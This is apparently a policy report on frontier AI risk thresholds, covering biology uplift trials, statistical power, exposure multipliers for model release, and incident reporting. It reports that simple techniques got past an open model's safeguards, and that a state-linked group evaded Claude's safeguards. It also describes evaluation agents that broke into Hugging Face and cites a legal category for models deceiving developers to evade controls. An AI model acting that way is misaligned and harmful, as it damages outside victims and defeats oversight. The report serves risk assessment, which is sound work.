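Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, Brent and McKelvey report that current models can guide users through the recovery of a live virus. This is evidence that the models can give relevant instructions, but not that novices could follow them successfully. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the physical barriers still hold but are eroding, so any reassurance from these barriers is temporary.

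A second look at the Active Site trial provides better evidence. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the laboratory tasks. Of the 60 participants with AI models who had requested materials, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and the models had often given incorrect advice. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 completed the task, the original count made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

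The hands-on success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 of 29 (41%), not 12 of 56 (21%). The task is much like the two-stage example above. About 48% of the 60 participants had a workable plan, and 41% of those completed the work, so 20% succeeded overall. Perfect advice might have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25, while perfect hands-on skill with the same advice would have raised it to 29. In this task, imperfect advice and imperfect skill were about equally important obstacles.

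The figure of 25 is probably optimistic. The people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with such a plan. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the 41% runs from roughly 24% to 61%. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, so a practical barrier remained even in a harmless exercise.

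Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence that novices still can't benefit. Nobody has repeated the trial with a newer model, so we don't know how many more novices would succeed with one.

### AI in ordinary laboratories

Researchers can study harmless laboratory work far more freely than weapons, but they have only recently begun to build tests that resemble it. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks consist of narrow knowledge questions, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Their benchmark has 750 expert-written tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine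 laboratory tasks. It is meant to include the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out.

In the similarly named *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether agents can decide what to do next. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave each agent the evidence available at the time, and compared its choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for identifying what something was, but only 21% for choosing or ranking options. On experiment design, the best agent met 9% of the criteria.

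The agents often had the necessary knowledge. For each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint that pointed to evidence it already had, and it then got all five right. They knew the answers when they wrote the hints, but a user wouldn't. An experienced scientist would still be more likely than a novice to ask the right question, so the same model could be much more useful to an expert.

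The low scores are weak evidence that models are safe. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, is looking for partners to buy similar data, so it benefits from showing a gap. More importantly, the tasks involve original research in fields such as drug discovery. A novice trying to produce a known threat would need help with an existing procedure rather than good judgement about which hypothesis to test next. That judgement matters more for the thresholds on novel weapons.

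High scores on ordinary lab work are also hard to translate into risk. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a common laboratory procedure 79-fold. That doesn't make any stage of an attack 79 times more likely to succeed. If the ordinary procedure already produced enough material, the improvement might save time and money without changing the chance of success.

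Automation could eventually remove the need for some manual skill. Anterola and colleagues describe systems including the Virtual Lab, which designed 92 small antibody-like proteins that researchers then confirmed in experiments, and LabOS, which combines AI agents with smart glasses and robots to assist people at work. Neither demonstrates an attack, and both operate in legitimate laboratories with trained staff and proper equipment, which an attacker might not have. Competence in a laboratory is also weak evidence of competence in delivery, most of which happens outside one.

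The test closest to a company threshold is a simulation by Sequitur Research, which Turner also describes. In it, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms, including operating instruments and recovering from mistakes, without further guidance. This resembles part of OpenAI's Critical level, under which a model connected to equipment completes the full production cycle of a threat by itself. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

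## Uplift: experiments on what people achieve with AI help

A threshold based on how much a model helps people requires evidence of what they achieve with it, because the model's own test score doesn't show what a novice can do with it. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign similar people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked AI might already be more capable or more determined than the rest.

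Researchers can express uplift as either the ratio or the difference between the success rates of the group with AI help and the comparison group. Both figures depend on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose that 12% of novices complete a task with a new model. The success rates of the comparison groups below are also hypothetical.

| What the comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
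|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 5% | 2.4× | 7 points |
| Today's internet, without AI | 6% | 2× | 6 points |
| The internet and an older AI model | 9% | 1.3× | 3 points |

OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the first comparison, and Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the second. Anthropic's example for novel weapons, which compares against a world with the best models of 2023, resembles the third. If all three companies required a doubling, the same model would meet the requirement in the first two rows but not the third.

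Comparing a model with its predecessor shows what one release adds, but it can hide a large cumulative change. If each generation raised the success rate by 30% over the one before, no single release would double it, but after four generations people would succeed 2.9 times as often as at the start.

Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this problem, but researchers can't give participants the internet as it was in 2021. Today's internet has newer instructional videos and AI-written pages. Researchers usually let the comparison group use the current internet but block chatbots.

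### Written plans and computer-based tasks

In the first trials, people only made plans. In a study that RAND published in January 2024, participants planned hypothetical biological attacks with or without AI, and the group without AI could use the internet. Anterola and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. They list this result beside GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so RAND must have tested earlier models, and the study is now mostly of historical interest.

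Anthropic has run trials that score the laboratory protocols (step-by-step procedures) people produce with and without its models. Anterola and colleagues cite the results from the company's system cards, which are reports it publishes with new models. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of a 2× marker Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

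The apparent near miss and the drop that followed may be noise. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals. Suppose each group had ten people, the average scores were 30 and 59 out of 100, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points. The 95% interval around 1.97× would then run from about 1.2× to 3.1×, so the trial couldn't show whether the true value was above or below 2×.

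It is also unclear how a doubled score changes the risk. A protocol that scores 59 may still contain a single mistake that makes it fail, in which case the person's chance of success hasn't doubled. For the later Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that no single plan was both "highly uplifted and likely to succeed".

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's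 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 right for every 19 wrong, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from about 5% to over 17%, so participants with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

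The results for individual tests also depend on the measure.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4× | 23 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0× | 31 points |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7× | 61 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9× | –5 points |

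The Virology Capabilities Test shows the largest uplift as a ratio (from 5% to 28%), but the coding task shows by far the largest in percentage points (from 17% to 78%). The percentage-point difference matters more for expected harm. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, a rise of 61 points adds more harm than a rise of 23.

AI didn't help on Long-Form Virology, where both groups received the published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, since participants no longer had to search for the information. If so, uplift can disappear when the comparison group has one good source. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, which may have contributed to the result.

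Novices with AI also beat the expert score on three of the four tests that had one. But the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results on the question-based tests also come from the group of ten, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of answers from hundreds of people.

On a test of molecular biology, novices using AI scored 25%, while AI alone scored 49%. Many of the novices would have scored higher if they had copied the model's answer. The measured uplift was therefore well below what the models could have provided to someone who knew when to trust them.

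### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the organisation Active Site tested whether AI could help novices do hands-on biology work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

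The participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

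The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For most of the trial, the available models were ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, because GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. The internet group could watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Neither group could ask another person for help, so the trial measures uplift for someone working alone.

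The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

AI may have helped with easier parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that gap met the standard. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Counting only people who kept attending could also distort the comparison if access to AI affected who gave up.

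Markers such as 2× can also be impossible to reach when many people succeed without AI. On this task 55.3% did, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8.

The AI group led more consistently on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task. In a statistical model, the probability that AI users tended to get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

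Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks after seeing that few people had completed the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI making success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task. An attack would involve several, so the uplift across a whole attack could be larger. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 at each of three stages, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The trial doesn't show this compounding, since its estimate for the core sequence, from the same model, is a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

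### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. A panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than the researchers or the panel had expected, and so few people completed the sequence that the trial had little power to detect moderate effects.

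The table assumes a 6.6% success rate without AI and the usual two-sided test at the 5% significance level, which checks for a difference in either direction.

| True success rate with AI | Ratio | Power with 76 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4× | 9% | about 1,600 |
| 13.2% | 2× | 27% | about 320 |
| 19.8% | 3× | 67% | about 100 |
| 33% | 5× | 99% | about 35 |

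If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost three times out of four. Hong and colleagues give a somewhat higher power, about 36%, for an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%. Their test was one-sided, so it looked only for an improvement, which makes an improvement easier to detect.

The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Ten completions in the AI group would have been almost exactly double the internet group's rate, but still not statistically significant.

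The 95% interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24× to 2.62×, so the result is compatible with anything from AI reducing completions by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them. "No significant effect" therefore doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair reading. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't produce a fivefold improvement, but it doesn't show whether they produced a twofold one.

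Ruling out an effect can take even more people than finding one. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excluded a doubling. A developer using a trial to show that its model was below a 2× threshold would therefore need about six times as many people as this trial had.

The size of effect a trial must be able to detect depends on the threshold. The forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute associated a fivefold improvement with a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. A trial with 76 people per group would almost certainly detect an improvement that large, but it would be far too small for a 2× marker like Anthropic's.

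Researchers can get more statistical power from the same number of people by choosing easier tasks, allowing more time or counting intermediate steps. But someone who reaches step four of a procedure is further from causing harm than someone who finishes it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, but the trial ended before anyone could check.

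### Why good models gave little help

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, so the models' age can't explain why uplift was large on computer-based tasks and small in the laboratory. Differences in the tasks or the users must account for most of the gap.

Laboratory work requires manual skill, some of which may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

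Inexperience with AI may also have mattered. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, and those in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. However, neither using AI more nor uploading more images was associated with significantly more success at growing cells. This is weak evidence that participants didn't just need to use the models more, although people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

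A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. The November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND supports this. On the DNA task, only 29 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Most of those without a workable plan had chosen the wrong components from a list, a purely computational step that a good model should be able to help with.

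This changes the explanation for the failures but not the measured uplift, because a novice who fails after bad advice has still failed. The 2025 models gave these participants little help with the task.

The reanalysis matters more for predictions about newer models. Because 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a future trial could find greater uplift. This seems likely for the step they examined. With perfect advice, about 25 people in the AI group might have succeeded at the DNA task instead of 12. The internet group's success rate was slightly higher than the AI group's actual rate, so the uplift would have been about twofold at most. A difference that large would probably have been statistically significant even in a trial of this size.

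But better answers don't guarantee better results, because participants may ignore correct advice or follow it badly. A comparison of models' answers also can't reproduce a conversation that lasts for weeks, in which each reply affects what the person tries and asks next. A new model could help more than the comparison suggests if it caught errors early, or less if the remaining difficulties were mostly in manual work. Only a new trial with a comparison group could show how much the uplift has changed.

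### Newer models, experts and cyberattacks

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026, although the models have changed considerably in the meantime. Hindustan Times quotes an August statement by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The statement is about the model's ability, and the article describes no new trial of what people achieve with it.

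Trials are slow compared with model releases. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's senior authors says the trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the faster benchmark tests are good predictors. This would work only if a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the months between trials was tolerable.

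The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a major biology benchmark. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million. The actual cost might be lower, since METR says most of the costs are fixed and testing an additional model is cheap once participants are in place. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a complicated operation.

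There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of whether AI helps experts. Anthropic's trials included experts but tested them on written protocols, not laboratory work. This gap is serious for thresholds on novel weapons, because those thresholds concern help to people who already have advanced skills. Results for novices don't show how much experts would gain. Experts have less to learn, but they are better at asking precise questions and noticing wrong answers, so they might gain more or less than novices do.

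Expert trials would be harder to run. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that the work needs stricter oversight. A ratio of success rates may also be the wrong measure. If 60% of experts completed a task without AI, the ratio could not exceed 1.7×, even if AI let them finish in a tenth of the time.

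For cyber, Anterola and colleagues base their estimates on simulated attacks in which models act alone, and Murray and colleagues base theirs on expert judgement. Neither approach compares what people achieve with and without AI. A trial could randomly assign people to attack the same cyber range with or without a model. Novices without AI would probably almost never finish a 32-step attack, so the ratio of the two groups' success rates would be enormous or impossible to calculate. The difference between the rates would be more useful. When a model can complete the attack by itself, the novice's result might depend mostly on the model.

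Professional attackers might instead use AI to carry out more attacks. A criminal group that already succeeds half the time could use AI to run five attacks in the time it once needed for one, without improving its success rate. This would multiply expected harm by five, but a trial that gave each participant one target and recorded only success or failure would show no uplift. To detect the increase, researchers would have to give participants many targets and count how many they compromised in a fixed time.

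## Exposure: who can misuse a released model, and what incidents reveal

A hacking model that only a few approved security researchers can use adds much less to crime than one that anyone can download. The two differ in exposure, which depends mainly on how a model is released.

If a developer keeps a model in-house, an outsider can misuse it only by stealing it or working through an insider. Vetted access also lets in approved customers, some of whom may not be who they claim to be. Under public access almost anyone can open an account, but requests still pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter them and ban users. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses this control. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and that users can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

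### Putting a number on release conditions

Anterola and colleagues express these differences as a multiplier on the added harm, with public access set at 1. They multiply four parts and add a fifth:

multiplier = (access × retained ability × throughput × missed detection) + leakage

Most of the measurements below come from their list of what an audit would need.

| Part | Meaning | What an auditor could measure |
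|---|---|---|
| Access | The share of would-be attackers who can get an account | How often identity checks accept false applicants or front companies |
| Retained ability | How much of the model's ability is left after refusals and filters | How often people get past the safeguards, and how well the model then performs |
| Throughput | How much work an attacker can get done | Whether usage limits hold when one person has several accounts |
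| Missed detection | The share of misuse that monitoring fails to catch | How much planted misuse the monitoring misses |
| Leakage | Use outside the official route | Rates of account theft and insider misuse, and the security of the weights |

The multiplier varies with the attacker's skill, because a state agency can pass as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

| Release condition | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, state-level attackers | Added harm per year |
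|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Every multiplier is a guess by Anterola and colleagues, who call the values "uncited author priors". They don't break most of them down into the five parts, but they do estimate access under vetting, at 0.01 for the least skilled attackers and nearly 1 for states. Dividing the vetted multipliers by these figures gives about 0.1 for both groups, so they must be assuming that the other safeguards remove about 90% of the exposure even for someone who has passed the identity check.

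Some of the guesses look doubtful. One is that filters work better against states than against petty criminals. This could be right if filters detect a sophisticated exploit more easily than a harmless-looking phishing email, but states should also be best at getting around them.

The figure of 2 for open weights is no better supported. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the same budget would buy about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. Attackers also need targets and a way to get paid, so the true multiplier is probably well below 45, but there is no evidence that it is 2.

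### What vetted access would have to achieve

Anterola and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable level of harm to the exposure that would produce it. To bring the $67.9 billion in harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access (1 ÷ 67.9). For a limit of $500 million, the figure would be 0.74%. They present these figures as audit targets and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet them. The targets also depend on the cost of cybercrime, which is uncertain. For the $1 billion limit, the target would be 7.4% at the low end of the cost range and 0.74% at the high end.

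Suppose identity checks admit one attacker in ten, and filters, usage limits and monitoring each stop half of the remaining attackers. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of attackers get through, which meets the 1.5% target. But if stolen accounts and insiders add another 0.5%, the total is 1.75% and the developer misses the target. If they added more than 1.5%, the developer would miss it however good the other safeguards were.

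Multiplying averages can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. If identity checks let through 10% of attackers and monitoring misses 10%, multiplying the two gives 1%. But if the same skilled tenth of attackers beat both, the true figure is 10%, and the added harm is $6.8 billion instead of $0.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues partly allow for this by giving skilled attackers higher multipliers. Their guesses for vetted access give about 0.5% overall, so vetted access would miss the target if the true figure were a little more than three times as high.

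### What developers publish about their safeguards

One of the few direct comparisons of safeguards comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards.

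Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, so the second result needs independent confirmation. There is some for open models. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work. Removing safeguards also doesn't seem to reduce a model's abilities much. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

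These tests address only one of the five parts, retained ability. Even for that part, a success rate per attempt can understate an attacker's chance of success. Someone who can keep trying will probably get through eventually, even with a technique that rarely works, unless monitoring catches them first. A developer would therefore need to publish how quickly it bans persistent users as well as how often its filters block an attempt.

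Testers would also need about 200 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1.5%. That is feasible for filters and identity checks, but much harder for weight theft or insider corruption, which are rare and which a developer may never discover. Anterola and colleagues say that the measurements are scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public.

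### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a closed model reduces exposure only until attackers can download an open one that is about as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

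In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best models of February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only those of November 2025 on simulated network attacks. AISI gives the network attack comparison less weight because it used fewer tests.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures show a narrowing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in overall ability at about three months in October 2025, slightly less than the later estimate. And Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of the index built for cyber, reports a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

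The estimated lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kumari reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. A difference of six could easily be chance. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which is probably the most reliable of the three results because it doesn't rest on a single benchmark.

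Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's simulated network takeover, but Mythos Preview did just two months later. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump. The ExploitBench result suggests that GLM-5.3 has repeated at least part of it.

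The multipliers give a rough idea of how much harm a delay might prevent. Suppose a developer restricts a model like Mythos Preview to vetted users, and an equally capable open model appears six months later. Compared with public access, vetting would avoid about $34 billion of added harm in those six months. After that, the open model would add harm at a rate of $136 billion a year, and restrictions on the closed model could do little to reduce it. The dollar figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but the pattern holds for any multipliers that rank open weights above vetted access.

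Access to a model can also change quickly. In mid-August, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By the end of September, the weights were available to anyone. An assessment that assumed restricted access in August would have been out of date within weeks.

### What real incidents can calibrate

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The incident shows that Claude's cyber ability worked on real, defended systems, which tests on undefended cyber ranges cannot show. It also provides evidence about two parts of the exposure formula, since the attackers got past Claude's safeguards and Anthropic eventually detected them through monitoring.

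The incident doesn't give a usable success rate. If "a small number" means two, the rate is about 7%, and if it means five, it is about 17%. Either figure would describe one campaign, by one skilled group, that a developer happened to detect. We don't know how many other campaigns failed unnoticed, or succeeded without anyone tracing them to an AI model. The incident also doesn't show uplift, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI.

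The second case had no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were working together against one target, so this is more like one success, not 700 independent attempts, in an unknown number of evaluations that might have gone the same way. OpenAI could presumably count those evaluations, which would make this success rate easier to estimate than a criminal's.

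The intrusion also casts doubt on the multiplier of about zero that Anterola and colleagues assign to internal use. They consider insiders, compromise and theft, but not a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is testing it. One incident isn't enough to determine the multiplier, but it shows that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk.

Other evidence is thinner. Axios mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This suggests that attackers are already using tools no developer can switch off, but a count of attempts is again missing.

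Incidents are more useful for estimating harm per successful attack, because investigators can add up the damage from a particular break-in. They can also show that a threshold is too high, if a model below it causes serious damage, but a year without serious incidents can't show that the threshold is low enough, since it may only mean that few people tried.

The success rate of AI-assisted attacks is hard to estimate, partly because developers usually can't tell whether a suspicious request led to a successful attack, and victims usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used. An estimate would require matching developers' records of requests with victims' records of break-ins, but developers have no record of the requests when attackers run the model on their own computers.

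### What the law requires companies to report

SB 53 is partly an attempt to fill such gaps. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy to use. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
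- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This leaves out most of the harm in the cyber calculation. A ransomware attack that cost one company $4 million would not qualify, even if a model had carried out the whole attack. The espionage campaign killed nobody and caused no known damage on the statutory scale, so it probably wouldn't qualify either. The Hugging Face intrusion would count only if it fitted the last category.

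The European rules are broader. Under the Code of Practice, signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and serious harm to health or property. A report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it, and may include data on related near misses. But neither system collects a full count of failed or blocked attempts, so even complete reporting wouldn't supply the missing denominator, the total number of attempts.

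Little of this information is public. California must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and the European reports go to regulators. Ziosi thinks California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The most useful addition for calibration would be regular figures from developers on how many attempted attacks they detected, how many they blocked and how many they later learned had succeeded.

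### Defensive use as the missing offset

All the added-harm figures leave out AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues allow for it by discounting the harm from the four mass-market kinds of crime, which make up $49.65 billion of the added harm. Applying that discount also loosens the audit target.

| Assumed discount on mass-market crime | Total added harm | Exposure that would bring it to $1 billion |
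|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| 25% | $55.5 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| 75% | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |

The discounts and the choice of where to apply them are both assumptions. Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature against mass-market crime, but acknowledge that this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even the largest discount only roughly doubles the permitted exposure, so the audit target remains strict.

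These discounts may still be too small, because they apply only to the crime that AI adds, and defenders can use the same tools against crime that would have happened anyway. The four mass-market rows total $260 billion a year in the baseline. If defensive AI reduced that by 19%, it would offset roughly what attackers are assumed to add with AI in those rows. Nobody has established whether it does, so AI could either increase or decrease mass-market crime overall.

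Defence also depends on how a model is released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Vetted access is meant to help defenders while keeping attackers out, but it also excludes defenders who aren't on the list. Open weights are available to all defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself during the July intrusion. To account for these effects, the calculation would need a multiplier for defenders as well as one for attackers.

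A count of vulnerabilities found doesn't give the size of the offset either, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. To estimate the offset, researchers would need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would otherwise have found, and how many users had installed the fixes by then.

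## The pace of AI progress: measuring an acceleration

The most demanding thresholds for automated AI research are based on the speed of AI progress because there is no single kind of attack from which to estimate harm. Anterola and colleagues add that research done largely by AI has no precedent, but they expect it to make other dangers worse. Defenders would have less time to prepare for each new generation of models, and developers might understand their own models less well, which would make the models harder to control.

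In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research has the same weakness. A rule about speed can include a number, but this one refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" without saying how much acceleration is substantial.

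### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses the common minimum threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose these figures to reconcile the companies' existing wording. OpenAI's Critical level amounts to a fivefold pace for "several months" (its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks), and Anthropic's threshold to a doubled pace over a full year. These rules can demand the same amount of extra progress:

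extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × baseline rate × duration

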